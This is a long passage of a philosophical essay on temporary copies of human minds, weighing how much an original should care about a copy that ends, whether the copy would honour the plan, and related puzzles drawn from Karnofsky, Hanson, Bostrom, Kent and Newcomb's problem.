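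One reader of Wei Dai's post said selfishness was no mystery, because you are connected only to your own nervous system and feel only your own pains. Wei Dai answered that this was the first design, which has the flaw just described. Another reader thought an agent could refer to itself without any description, as a memory address refers to whatever is stored there on that computer. The same address on another computer refers to different data. This explains how people can be selfish without being born with a description of themselves, but it also implies the quarrel between original and copy, since "me" will refer to someone new as soon as the copy wakes.

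A third suggestion was that people have no selfish values and only act as if other people's experiences were less real than their own. If so, a copy that takes the 1 unit is mistakenly treating the other copy's experiences as less real. The reader who suggested this doubted that neuroscience alone could show which account is right, because deciding what counts as evidence already involves a moral judgement.

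Wei Dai leaves open what a selfish agent should do about the flaw. It could freeze its values. If it did this the evening before copying, it would permanently care about both successors equally. Or it might decide that letting observations narrow its concern was a mistake, and try to undo the narrowing. If it undid all of it, back to before its first observation, it would no longer be selfish and would count the copy's good fully, along with everybody else's.

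### Is "it will happen to me" a reason?

All of this assumes that people have a special reason to care about what happens to themselves. Guillot and O'Brien (2022), in *Self Matters*, defend that assumption with an example. You are one of ten participants in a drug trial, in which one person got a new diabetes drug and the rest got a placebo. Halfway through, scientists discover that whoever took the drug will very probably become paralysed. You feel sorry for that person, but when you learn that it is you, you feel a different kind of concern.

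The copy in Karnofsky's hotel room gets the same sort of news. It knew the night before that somebody with its memories would stop existing the next evening. It learns from the video call only that it is that person.

The philosopher Kieran Setiya doubts that such news gives anyone a further reason to care. On his account, you can think of yourself as "I" because you know your own beliefs, posture and actions without having to infer them. He questions why you should care more about a person merely because you know them in this way. He thinks it is reasonable to love yourself, or any other human being, but you aren't rationally required to. An agent who agrees with him can reasonably love the original, the copy or both.

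Guillot and O'Brien answer that Setiya's account leaves out action. Besides knowing yourself in a special way, you also move yourself in a special way. Someone with a paralysed hand could type by pushing it around with the other hand, using it as a tool, but people don't normally use themselves as tools when they type. Anyone who sets goals and chooses means also has to take their own judgement seriously, or nothing they choose would seem worth choosing. Guillot and O'Brien conclude that each of us has a reason to care about ourselves that doesn't depend on our being useful for something else.

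If an agent has a reason to care about whoever its intentions directly guide, that reason seems to divide when the agent is copied. The evening before the copying, the agent's intention to write the first half of the report will guide the copy's hands as directly as its intention to write the second half will guide the original's, so the reason seems to extend to both. The morning after, the original can't move the copy's hands, so it has this kind of reason to care about itself but not about the copy.

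But it doesn't give a value for w. Guillot and O'Brien insist that your future matters to you in a different way from other people's, which needn't mean it matters more. Caring about your future also needn't mean caring about your comfort. A resistance fighter can care about her future as her own and still give up her life, because what she wants from that future is to do the right thing.

### New matter

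Many people would set w at zero because the copy is made of different matter. Labukt argues that if you shouldn't care selfishly about a replica, then replacing your molecules one at a time over a tenth of a second would hardly be better than replacing them all at once. Replacing a random 99.9% of them would be nearly as bad as replacing them all. Your body already replaces most of its molecules, only more slowly. In one study of living human brain tissue that Labukt cites, proteins turned over at about 0.15% an hour. At that rate, half of them are replaced in about 20 days. Labukt concludes that you have little selfish reason to care about what happens to you in a year, and practically none in ten.

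One can object to the step from fast replacement to slow replacement. McMahan thinks the speed of replacement matters, while Peter Unger thinks that even replacement within a tenth of a second is harmless if the pieces are small enough. Labukt replies with two versions of an infection whose only symptom is hunger. One halves the remaining original molecules every 10 days for 20 days, and the other does so every 2 days for 4 days, so both leave a quarter of the original molecules. It would be odd to hope desperately for the slower one. Labukt finds the conclusion depressing and claims only that we should take it seriously.

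Suppose an agent's selfish concern for its future halves every 60 days, an invented rate. Forty years of good days, 14,600 in all, are then worth about as much to the agent tonight as 87 undiscounted days, while the benefit of meeting this week's deadline keeps nearly all its value. It would make little sense for the agent to protect its distant future by refusing to run a copy.

Nearly everyone is confident that they have a selfish reason to save for old age, although the person who spends the money will have few of their present molecules. If that confidence is justified, then being made of new matter isn't enough reason to give the copy's good no weight. Someone who wants to exclude the copy needs another reason, such as the gradual, unbroken replacement of matter that connects the original to its older self, or the fact that the original still exists.

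### What a utility function may contain

Decision theory doesn't determine how much weight an agent should give its copy's good. One reader of Wei Dai's post pointed out that he could care about the number of ducks in a pond near where he grew up, even though he can't see it. He would care about the ducks themselves, since otherwise he could take a drug that made him believe there were plenty. A utility function can likewise give a copy's good any weight, as long as the agent's preferences are consistent. An agent that finds it doesn't care about its copy makes no error in reasoning if it reports that it loses nothing when the copy ends.

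Whether a self-interested agent should care about the copy's good depends on why it cares what happens to the original tomorrow, and whether that reason also applies to the copy. The agent can't answer by pointing to its utility function, because the question is whether that function leaves out something the agent has reason to want.

Intermediate weights are reasonable too. Karnofsky imagines someone splitting his brain and joining each half to half of another person's. He would care about the two resulting people more than about strangers but less than about himself an hour from now. Dufner discusses philosophers who think friends are partly "other selves", because friends share beliefs and intentions much as one person's earlier and later selves do. A copy that shared all the original's beliefs until last night would be closer than any friend. But if shared beliefs are enough, a self-interested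 agent also has to give some weight to its friends' good, and much ordinary kindness would count as self-interested.

### How much the weight matters

An agent that can't decide on a weight may not need to. When L is greater than 0.6, the rule for running a copy comes down to whether w is below 2.5 / (L − 0.6). The break-even weights are:

| Charge for the ending (L) | Running the copy pays if |
|---|---|
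| 1 good day | w has any value from 0 to 1 |
| 3.1 | w is below 1 |
| 10 | w is below about 0.27 |
| 100 | w is below about 0.025 |
| 14,600 | w is below about 0.00017 |

A self-interested agent can leave undecided how much weight to give the copy's good if it counts running the copy as a loss of one day. If it counts the loss as much larger, it has to consider how sure it is that the copy is somebody else.

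Suppose an agent is 99% sure that the copy's good is no part of its own, but would count it fully if it were. Averaging over this uncertainty, the agent gives the copy's good a weight of 0.01. It then expects to gain just under 2.5 days if the charge is one day, and about 1.5 days if the charge is 100 days. If the charge is 14,600 days, it expects to lose more than 143 days, so it should write the whole report itself.

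## Would the copy keep to the agreement?

Even an agent who gives no weight to the copy's good needs the copy to write half a report. The gain of 2.5 good days in the running example depends on that work, and the copy may prefer to spend its only day on something else.

### The morning in the hotel room

In Karnofsky's sketch, the person who orders the copy is already digital but lives much as people do today. When the copy learns on the call that it is the temporary one, it protests that it only wanted help with a report: "I didn't want to BE the copy!" The original concedes the point and turns to some notes from the company that sold the service.

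The original starts with the good part, dinner after the day's work. When the copy asks whether it will then die, the original says that it will just go to sleep, and compares this with any other night. Perhaps you stop existing whenever you lose consciousness, and a new person with your memories wakes up the next day. If so, the copy's night differs only in that tomorrow's person won't remember today. The copy isn't convinced. The original's argument is close to Hanson's about the forgotten party, and the copy knew as much philosophy as the original when they went to bed, so it is unlikely to hear anything new.

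The original then says that people they both care about are counting on them, that they signed up for this, and that the copy has the more enjoyable half of the report. If the copy refuses, the original will cancel the restaurant, and the copy will spend the day in a hotel room with a few blocks of street outside. It will go to sleep that night either way, so refusing can't save it at this stage. It can either work and have a good dinner or spend the day idle without one, and Karnofsky imagines that some people would do the work.

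If the copy still refuses, the original offers it retirement in a slower community, where it may need a new job and new friends. The copy doesn't want to move. The original points out that the company explained all this, and the copy replies, "I guess I just pictured myself as the permanent one." The copy's last option is to stay at full speed as the original's twin. They would have to work out how to share one set of jobs and relationships, and the ban on further temporary copies would apply because they would have shown they weren't suited to making them.

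So the copy can help and end, help and retire, or stay as a twin. In the running example, it gets 0.6 good days if it helps and ends, and perhaps 14,600 if it stays. A copy that cares only about itself will hold out to stay as a twin. The ban on further copies would hardly deter it, since it gives up only the right to put another copy in the position it has just refused.

A copy with a family may choose differently. If it stays on as a twin, its spouse is still married to the original. Retirement could be better if a copy of the spouse has retired too, and Karnofsky notes that couples would probably have to coordinate their copies for this reason. A copy of a parent might even prefer to end rather than make the children deal with two of the same parent.

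The original also can't bluff, because the copy remembers everything the original planned before the copying. If the original thought they could always pay for retirement as a last resort, the copy knows that refusing will get it retirement. The first offer is final only if the original meant it to be, or left the decision to someone else, such as the company.

### What the copy agreed to

One person considers the plan and approves it the evening before. By morning there are two people, and the copy bears the burden of the plan while the original meets the deadline.

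Whether the earlier consent binds the copy depends partly on who gave it. If the copy is the person who agreed, the original can hold it to the agreement, but then the person who stops existing tonight is also the person who ordered the copy, and it is hard to see why they should have set w at zero. If the copy is somebody new, w can be zero, but nobody can consent on a stranger's behalf to working for a day and then ceasing to exist. An original who thinks of the copy as somebody else therefore can't rely much on "we signed up for this".

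Even if the copy is the person who agreed, it may be free to change its mind. Someone who makes a plan alone can drop it the next day. A promise has to be made to someone, and before the copying the only other party was the company. People can also withdraw consent to serious things until the last moment, as patients can with surgery.

The original has a stronger claim because it relied on the copy. It left half the report unwritten, and by nine in the morning it may be too late to write the whole report alone. Letting somebody rely on you creates some obligation, perhaps enough for a day's work, though surely not enough to make you give up forty years. Under the first offer, the copy will end whether it works or not, so its choice is only about the work. When it holds out for a longer life, it is also disputing the ending, and it could consistently think that it owes the original the work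 without being obliged to give up its life.

Karnofsky made his character only half listen to the company to make the scene vivid. He expects that most people would have the conversation in their heads before going ahead, and that companies might require consultations. A useful consultation would have the customer imagine waking in the hotel room, because people are bad at this without help. In all our experience of planning, the same person bears the burden and gets the benefit. Somebody who sets an alarm for five o'clock to catch a cheap flight suffers in the morning and enjoys the saving later. So we naturally picture the copying as a night's sleep followed by finding half a report on the desk.

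Oesterheld, in *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, is more hopeful about the copy's attitude. Oesterheld expects emulations to feel more responsible for their own existence than humans do, because somebody with their own mind decided to create them, and so to be less likely to resent it. Hanson similarly expects emulations who can veto copies of themselves to feel more ownership of their lives. Oesterheld adds that resentment is still possible, citing Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, which opens with a new copy who resents having been made.

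The people most willing to sign up may be the least likely to keep the agreement. An egoist might readily order a copy because the copy will be somebody else. But the copy would also be an egoist, so it would have no selfish reason to care about the deadline. If an agent instead cares equally about both successors, and still does after the copying, the copy will count the original's 2.5 days as its own gain. A low w removes the penalty for the ending, but it can also make the copy more likely to refuse.

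### What a refusal costs

Suppose the copy refuses to write anything, and the original can't bring itself to end a copy that is asking to live. The original loses the 2.5 and pays another 5 for the copy's retirement. If p is the chance of a refusal, the original's expected gain is

2.5(1 − p) − 5p = 2.5 − 7.5p.

The original's expected gain is zero when p, the chance that the copy refuses, is one third. At a refusal chance of one in ten, the original expects to gain 1.75, but at one in two it expects to lose 1.25. The calculation doesn't include the copy's good, so even a purely self-interested agent with w = 0 has to do it.

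In Karnofsky's sketch, the copy has to do the work to earn its retirement. If it refuses, the original keeps the 2.5 but loses the 5, for a net loss of 2.5, and the break-even chance of a refusal rises to one half. That chance is much lower if a copy that refuses has to be kept running at full speed as a twin. At the earlier price of 0.5 a day for hardware, forty years of this would cost the original 7,300 good days, and the plan would be worthwhile only if the chance of a refusal was below about 1 in 2,900. The twin could presumably get a job and pay its own rent, which would greatly reduce the original's loss.

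A fund of five good days pays for only ten days of retirement at full speed, which costs 0.5 a day. Running the retiree more slowly gives the money time to earn interest. At a thousandth of human speed, the hardware costs 0.0005 good days per calendar day. A fund of 5 covers that indefinitely if it earns 0.01% a day, or about 3.7% a year, after inflation. To live on interest at full speed, the retiree would need a fund of 5,000.

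Slowing an emulation down can only cut its cost so far. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains that a slower emulation needs less computing power but just as much memory. Once memory is the main expense, slowing down further saves almost nothing. Hanson used rough figures for the brain to put the slowest worthwhile speed at around a ten-billionth of human speed, though this could be off by a factor of ten thousand in either direction. Someone living at that speed since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year. Grace remarks that at such speeds "immortality looks a lot like dying". If the civilization around the retiree lasted a thousand years, the retiree would experience about three seconds.

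A copy that understands this may ask how fast it would run in retirement before agreeing to retire. The original could offer a faster retirement, which would cost more, or a slow one among friends who run at the same speed. Karnofsky's company sells the second kind.

The agent is unsure whether a copy will refuse mostly because it is unsure of its own character. Copies that start from the same state and hear the same offer will probably give the same answer, so an agent who makes ten copies at once may get ten refusals. But this also means the first copy's answer helps predict what later copies will do. Suppose the agent thinks the first copy is as likely to refuse as not, and that later copies will do whatever the first one does. The first job has an expected loss of 1.25. If the first copy does the work, each later job brings in 2.5. The chance of that is one in two, so each later job adds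 1.25 to the plan's expected value. The plan breaks even with one later job and is worth trying with two or more.

### Workers who are at ease with ending

Hanson's emulations rarely refuse, mostly for economic reasons. He expects them to work about twelve hours in each day of their own time. A worker who goes on living also has to sleep and relax, so an hour of work takes two hours of hardware time. A spur starts rested and stops when the task is done, so it needs little more than one. A worker who wanted eight-hour days would need three times as much hardware time as a spur for the same work.

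Such a saving would matter less if wages were high, but in Hanson's economy copying continues until wages fall close to the cost of the hardware. In a 1994 essay, Hanson illustrates this with a contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. She agrees to be copied if she thinks the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living, even if it has to start with a loan for its own hardware. If she will accept less than other lawyers, her copies take their jobs until the wage falls to her minimum, and a large share of all contract lawyers are then copies of her.

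Attitudes to ending spread in the same way. Suppose that one worker in a thousand is willing to make short-lived copies. After twenty doublings, there are 1,048,576 of that worker, and the other 999 make up less than a thousandth of the workforce, even though nobody has changed their mind about death. In 1994 Hanson expected such selection to favour uploads who saw losing a failed copy as no worse than forgetting a drunken party. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* describes pressures towards groups of related emulations who are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group.

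Selecting for willing spurs may not make emulations calm about every kind of ending. *"Evicting" brain emulations* (MinibearRex, 2012) summarises a 2008 post in which Shulman considered established workers who lose their hardware when a slightly better model arrives. They would probably object, and could be dangerous if they were faster and more united than humans. Unlike a spur, which agrees to a short task before it exists as a separate person, a displaced worker may have made no such agreement.

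The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, reviewing Hanson's book on the blog Computational Complexity, doubted that emulations would want a short working life followed by a long, slow retirement. He thought that if they are copies of humans, they may be less rational than Hanson expects. Hanson replied in the comments that he was relying less on rationality than on culture, which can pressure people to accept what it requires of them. He went further in *An Interview of Robin Hanson On His New Book*, where Cerullo asked whether emulations might keep our idea of death. Hanson answered that there is no "reality" of personal identity, and that within wide limits we can choose what to regard as "me".

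Perhaps a whole society can choose this over several generations, but it is much harder for one person to do between going to bed and waking up in a hotel room. An ordinary person can learn very little about their own copy from the calm of Hanson's spurs, because the economy filters out people whose copies complain. The ban in Karnofsky's sketch filters people in the same way on a small scale. After a while, the only people still making temporary copies are those whose copies never refused, even though the ban doesn't persuade anyone to end quietly.

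### Threats instead of consent

In a review for Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, thought that employers wouldn't bother with consent. He asked why they wouldn't copy the most docile workaholics they could find and threaten them with hunger, pain or sudden death. Unlike free workers, slaves can't quit when an employer hurts them. He pointed out that fear of execution was a powerful motive even for Stalin's nuclear scientists.

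Caplan set out the argument in a later post. Most people won't regard emulations as human, and neither will the law. Humans will at first control which brains to copy and what the copies wake up to. Morality and law aside, the only reason to treat such workers well is that an employer doesn't know how much they can do. Copying lets the employer find out, by running a few dozen copies with life-or-death incentives and recording how well they perform. It can then demand the same from every other copy, on pain of torture. A revolt is unlikely, since employers will have selected the workers for docility. Caplan isn't troubled by this, because he doubts that emulations would be conscious. If they feel what the original would feel, as the discussion here assumes, it would be a catastrophe.

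In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered that threats of pain seem to be useful only for the most routine physical work, and are a poor way to make people think carefully or show initiative. He argued that emulations are best compared to the few hundred most productive people alive today, who aren't driven by fear of torture. He added in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment or die against their will.

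Hanson writes in *The Future of Slavery* that slave owners used close control and pain for jobs such as rowing galleys and picking cotton. Where a job needed judgement, they more often left the details to the slave, who might keep part of the income and eventually buy freedom. Hanson thinks that most emulations will have complex jobs, and that an ordinary debt would motivate them well enough. An emulation short of money can also stay free by running more slowly. Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that some of the post's historical statements were wrong, so the history deserves some caution.

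One of Caplan's readers doubted that human owners could supervise such a workforce at all. If an owner checks on fast emulations once a day, the emulations live through three or four years between checks, so the owner knows about as much about them as a shipping company once knew about a crew on a long voyage.

Hanson's answer is convincing for work that needs goodwill, but one of his concessions weakens his point about volunteers. If the law allows slavery and somebody enslaves even one productive emulation, copies of that one could fill every job where slavery is profitable, even if all the others are treated decently.

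Threats wouldn't help much with the report, either. The original can't frighten the copy with death, because the copy will end anyway. It could threaten pain, and an agent with w = 0 would have no selfish objection to that, only a moral one. But a frightened or resentful copy could write its half of the report badly instead of refusing openly, and the original may not notice until the client does.

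### Terms for future copies

Somebody who expects to be copied could set terms in advance. *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment*, a piece of fiction by DataPacRat dated 2040, gives an example. LoadBear is a man whose frozen brain was scanned. His copies let anyone download and run the scan if they accept his "Instrument of Precommitment", which works like a software licence.

The user may charge a copy for its running costs, but the debt must be reasonable, and the copy must go free if it has no fair chance of paying it off. The user may not torture a copy, and must allow it uncensored contact with at least one outside body from a list that includes the government of Canada. The user may run a copy slowly, but may not edit its mind without permission, or get it drunk and hold it to what it agreed to. By that standard, the consent given by the half-attentive customer in Karnofsky's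 sketch isn't very good either.

A user who no longer wants a copy is supposed to pause it and store the file, or give the file to somebody who will keep it. Returning a copy to an earlier state needs its prior consent, because that amounts to deleting the version that has been running. Ending an ordinary spur would therefore fall outside the usual terms unless the spur agreed to it.

LoadBear's copies have two selfish reasons to do as they promised. The user can slow or delete a copy that won't cooperate. Each copy also wants at least one LoadBear to survive indefinitely, which is more likely if LoadBears are known for keeping their word. A single spur won't live to benefit from a good reputation, but this one cares about the others who will. If the user breaks the terms, for instance by cutting off outside contact, the copy regards itself as free and will probably look for another server.

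A dishonest user could still run copies in secret. The FAQ says that such copies would have no reason to cooperate, and that the user would eventually have to delete them to keep the secret, risking a murder charge. That answer is reassuring only if somebody is likely to find out.

An original could use the rule about storage. Suppose there is a 0.4 chance that the copy will refuse if it faces deletion, but only a 0.1 chance if the original promises to keep its file. Suppose also that keeping the file reduces the original's gain by 0.1 good days. With deletion, the original expects 2.5 − 7.5 × 0.4 = −0.5, so the plan isn't worthwhile. With storage, it expects 2.5 − 0.1 − 7.5 × 0.1 = 1.65. The promise works only if the copy believes it, and the copy remembers how reliable the original is about things that no longer matter to the original. It would be sensible to give the file to somebody else.

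## Does the copy count if it only repeats what the original lives through?

A copy that bargains over its storage already has concerns that the original lacks, but in the first moment after copying, a copy may have no concerns or experiences of its own. Suppose the original is itself an emulation, and the operator starts a copy on a second machine from the same state and in an identical simulated room. Both minds then see, feel and think exactly the same things, so if the operator stops the copy after one second, it has had no experience that the original didn't also have. It is unclear whether that second adds to the value of the copy's time, or whether stopping the copy adds to L.

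Keeping two minds in sync would take care, because a memory error in one machine could make them diverge. In the discussion of *Are multiple uploads equivilant to extra life?*, one reader thought this would be extremely hard over a long run. Another replied that the computer game StarCraft already keeps players' computers in sync whenever people play each other online. A copy of a living human would differ from the original almost at once, because the two would see different things.

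### One experience or two

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state produce two experiences or one, which is a separate question from whether there are two people. He calls the first view Duplication. It holds that there are two experiences, which feel exactly alike. Unification holds that both brains produce a single experience.

One of Bostrom's arguments for Duplication is about pain. If Unification is true, copying a brain in agony adds no pain to the world. Torturing somebody would also add none if an exact match for the victim's brain state existed somewhere else. Bostrom thinks the universe is quite likely infinite, in which case chance will produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever we do. Unification would then imply that nobody can ever cause or prevent a pain.

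Unification would also make it hard to learn from observation. Astronomers measure the radiation left over from the early universe at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers with faulty instruments will get 3.1, but they are rare, so a reading of 2.7 is good evidence that the true figure is about 2.7. If identical experiences count only once however often they occur, mistaken readings are no longer rarer than correct ones.

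The only explicit opinion Bostrom could find in print was Arnold Zuboff's, which favoured Unification. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. Surgeons swap matching parts of the two brains, one small part at a time, until all the matter has changed places. If you were one of these brains, no single step would have moved you, yet you would end up at the other end of the table. Zuboff concluded that you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that there are two streams of experience throughout, whichever of them we decide to call you.

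A better argument for Unification is that computers are hard to count. Kent (2017) points out in *Replication Ethics* that we could regard one computer as several running in parallel by mentally dividing each wire lengthwise. If consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, it is hard to see why the number of wires should matter. A reader of *Are multiple uploads equivilant to extra life?* similarly compared running two identical simulations to running one on transistors twice the normal size. The larger transistors don't seem to give anyone extra life.

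Bostrom answers by imagining that a computer's wires are physically split in two. Picturing a plane along the middle of a wire changes nothing, but with a sheet of insulation there, each half could carry a different signal. Doing this throughout the computer makes two computers. Bostrom thinks the second experience appears at this point, before anyone moves the halves apart. He accepts that there may be a fractional number of experiences if the insulation leaks or the components work only by luck. A machine might produce 0.85 of a mind, which would feel just like a whole one. This is strange, but the alternative is that a minute improvement in the insulation suddenly creates a whole mind.

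Two separate machines are fully insulated from each other, so on Bostrom's account the copy's second is an additional experience. A good day with 16 waking hours has 57,600 seconds, so a good second is worth 1/57,600 of a good day. That is negligible for one copy, but 57,600 copies running in step for one second would together have a good day's worth of pleasure, whereas on Unification they would add nothing.

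### A hundred copies, or one

Someone can accept that there are two experiences and still deny that two are worth twice as much as one. Wei Dai tests this with a thought experiment in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*. You learn that you and everyone you know live in a simulation, and that 100 identical copies of it are running in sync. The organisation paying for the servers is nearly out of money. It can shut down 99 copies and keep the last one running until the end of the universe, or it can take a bet with a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all.

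The expected number of surviving copies is one either way, since 0.01 × 100 = 1, so an agent who values every copy equally should be indifferent. Wei Dai would choose the single certain copy and guesses that most people would too. He calls the intuition behind this "identical copy immortality", the idea that losing copies does little harm as long as one lives on. If that is right, L is close to zero for a temporary copy that has stayed identical to its original.

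One reader of the post preferred the certain copy simply because he disliked risk. Another replied that people avoid risking money because their first $100 is worth more to them than their last, so the first reader would still have to explain why the first simulation is worth more than the hundredth. A third reader imagined that somebody else had already paid to keep another 50 copies running. In that case the bet seems less frightening, presumably because everyone will survive somewhere whether or not the organisation wins.

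This intuition is hard to apply consistently. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in a separate branch of reality. So when you die in this branch, copies of you live on in others. If a surviving copy makes a death much less bad, we shouldn't mind dying very much. Wei Dai finds that the intuition applies less strongly to copies in other branches, and even less to copies in other possible worlds, but he has no theory of why.

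*MWI, copies and probability* describes a grenade with a quantum detonator that kills the person you throw it at in one branch and gives them $100 in the other. Somebody who sees no value in copies of themselves should welcome the money, but most people would call it attempted murder. Wei Dai identified three conflicting intuitions: people value their copies in other branches, they don't value copies that are merely elsewhere in space, and they see no morally relevant difference between the two. One reader objected that we would feel the same about a grenade controlled by an ordinary random device, which makes no copies, so our reaction may only show that we don't want to risk death.

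The grenade case looks a lot like running a copy for one second. In both cases, two people are exactly alike until one of them stops, and the survivor is better off. But without the grenade there would be living people in both branches, whereas without the copy there would be only the original. A person can therefore object to the grenade and still see no loss in running the copy.

### The same life, many times over

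Kent asks whether repeating a whole life is worthwhile. Alice is 21 and terminally ill, but her brain can be scanned before she dies. Operators could then emulate the rest of her life in a sealed computer, with a simulated world rich enough to make the life a good one. They could run exactly the same life N times, simultaneously or in sequence, or they could give one emulated life each to N different people dying of the same illness. All the lives would be equally good, and nobody outside would observe them.

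Kent finds no reason to prefer running the lives in parallel to running them in series. Choosing between N runs of Alice's life and N different lives is harder. If each life has value V, both options are worth NV, and repeating Alice's life would probably cost less because the operators need only one scan. But many of us feel that repeating her life adds less than giving a life to someone new, which Kent calls replication inferiority. Some feel that it adds nothing, which he calls replication futility.

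Kent is drawn to these intuitions himself. He might be happy to be promised an extra year as an emulation, but his gratitude for exact repeats of that year would be "at best muted". The usual explanation for diminishing value doesn't work here. We are less grateful for an eleventh orange because we have already had ten, but no Alice remembers the other runs. Kent concludes that he has no fully satisfactory answer and knows of nobody who claims to have one.

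Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, argues that repeats have value. He imagines a goldfish with a thirty-second memory swimming round a ring-shaped pool. Each lap takes two minutes and is exactly like the last, and the fish enjoys all of it as new. If you stopped the fish and explained that every lap is the same, it would still want to go round again, and preventing it from doing so would harm it. Schwitzgebel allows that the first lap may be special, so two laps may be worth less than twice as much as one.

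If Kent is right that series and parallel are equivalent, the argument also applies to two fish swimming in step in identical pools. Stopping one fish means one fewer happy lap, even though the other enjoys an identical one. By the same reasoning, a copy's pleasant second has some value even if the original is having an identical one.

It is also hard to ignore repeated pleasure without ignoring repeated pain. The philosopher Ben Bramble holds that purely repeated pleasures add nothing to a person's life. *Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False* (2019) argues that this view faces a dilemma. If repeated pains still count, pleasure and pain affect our lives in implausibly different ways. If they don't, an eternity of pleasure can be no better for somebody than an eternity of suffering. An agent who dismisses a copy's pleasant second as a repeat has to decide whether to dismiss a repeated second of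 agony too.

In a 2010 poll on the discussion forum LessWrong, readers said how much they would value an extra copy of themselves in a separate world that could never interact with their own. The suggested measure was how long they would dig a trench with a pickaxe to have the copy made. The poll covered copies that stay in step with the original and copies that only have the same probabilities of various futures. *MWI, copies and probability* reports that the overwhelming opinion was that neither kind was worth much. One reader, though, would dig for a day to get a first copy and perhaps another couple of hours for a second, and another would dig for as many years as he would to save his own life.

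One reader complained that the poll had no option for people who thought a copy would have negative value. If a copy would appear unless you dug to prevent it, you might choose to dig. That option is especially relevant to a temporary copy, since even a small loss from ending it can outweigh the value of a single pleasant day. The respondents were volunteers from a single forum, and the poll asked about making copies, not ending them, so it provides little evidence about how large L should be.

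### When the copies drift apart

Most temporary copies will soon see something their originals don't. The loss from ending a copy might then grow gradually, or it might appear in full at the first difference, if that difference makes the copy a separate person.

Suppose an agent would subtract 100 good days for the ending of someone whose loss the original's survival did nothing to make up for. If the charge appears all at once, it is 100 from the first difference onwards. If it grows gradually, suppose that the share of the loss that the original's survival makes up for halves every year. The charge after t years is then

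L = 100 × (1 − ½^t).

These figures are invented and ignore the future the copy would have had if the operator had left it running. The copy differs from the original straight away because it wakes in a hotel room, and the time it spends running is as good as an ordinary good day.

| Length of run | Good days the copy lives | Charge if it grows gradually | Charge if it appears at once |
|---|---|---|---|
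| One second | 0.00002 | 0.000002 | 100 |
| One hour | 0.06 | 0.008 | 100 |
| One year | 365 | 50 | 100 |

With the gradual charge, all three copies have lives worth more than the charge for ending them. With the sudden charge, an agent who gives the copy full weight shouldn't run it for an hour unless the original gains nearly 100 good days from the work. But running it for a year would be worthwhile even if the original gained nothing, leaving aside the cost of hardware.

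Because the loss jumps suddenly, trivial differences matter enormously. If the operator had shown both minds the same blank wall for the first second, ending the copy then would have meant no loss, but different wallpaper patterns would have made the loss 100 good days. Kent similarly argues that if a glitch briefly changed the shade of a single pixel in the visual field of one of two identical emulated lives, with no later effects, the value of the pair could hardly change.

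The gradual charge requires a measure of how different two lives are, and a rule for turning that difference into a loss. Time is only a rough guide, since an emulation running at a thousand times human speed lives through almost seventeen minutes in a second. Kent worries that a measure of difference might imply that two people who live very similar lives matter less than two who live very different ones, even if neither is a copy. He suggests that a sensible measure might treat any two existing humans as completely different, and warns that people could use other measures to dehumanise groups they dislike.

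An agent who is only deciding how great a loss a copy's ending would be can avoid this problem by counting just the memories and plans that the copy and the original both inherited from the person they were before the copying. Two strangers with similar jobs and houses didn't inherit memories and plans from the same person, so neither one's survival makes up for the other's death.

The gradual charge for ending a copy also shouldn't reduce how much the copy's feelings count. Anyone who thinks that two identical headaches count as one has to say what happens when the headaches begin to differ. Either the second headache suddenly starts to count, or two people with slightly different headaches suffer barely more than one person would. Duplication, the view that both headaches count from the start, avoids both answers. If Duplication is true, an agent who gives the copy full weight should count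 an hour of its agony in full, even though ending the copy after that hour would add a charge of only 0.008 of a good day.

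## Should you count the copies a predictor may run of you?

If a copy of you makes the same choices as you, someone could predict what you will do by putting the copy in the same situation, seeing what it chooses and then stopping it. Philosophers have argued since 1969 about a being who predicts people's choices. If the being does this by running copies, there may be temporary copies of you that you didn't ask for, and you may be one of them.

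### The predictor's two boxes

In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick was the first to discuss in print, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor that is almost never wrong has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that one, and left it empty if it expected you to take both.

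People who take one box usually leave with $1 million. Evidential decision theory favours taking one box because it ranks acts by what you should expect on learning that you have done them. Causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they bring about, seems to favour taking both, since the million is already there or not when you choose, and you get $1,000 more by taking both in either case.

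There may be a causal reason to take one box. In *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that you could base your choice on anything. His chooser thinks of a childhood memory, counts the letters in a few words from it, gets an odd number and takes one box. Aaronson argues that a predictor who can foresee that must be able to foresee everything else about the chooser too. He calls the task "you-complete" and concludes that the predictor must be running a simulation so detailed that it is another copy of you. You then can't tell whether you are the copy. If you are, your choice determines what later goes into the box, so it doesn't need to influence the past. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Aaronson calls this the only justification for taking one box that makes sense to him.

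The statistician Radford Neal made a similar argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* and later worked out the sum. Suppose you think you are equally likely to be the real person or the copy. If you are the copy, taking one box gains the real person $1,000,000. If you are the real person, it costs you $1,000. As Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calculates, taking one box is ahead by

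½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

This assumes that the copy cares about the real person. Neal expects the predictor to end the copy soon after it decides, so the copy will never spend the money. A copy that cared only about itself would have nothing to gain from either answer, so it should choose as if it were the real person, which under causal decision theory means taking both boxes. The real person would reason the same way and leave with $1,000. So an agent that cares only about its own body once copied loses $999,000 here. Neal finds such indifference bizarre, since it would seem to extend to one's own future self.

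This sum leaves out L, the charge for the copy's ending, because the predictor stops the copy whether the copy takes one box or two. An agent who counts L has to subtract it from both options, so the difference is still $499,500.

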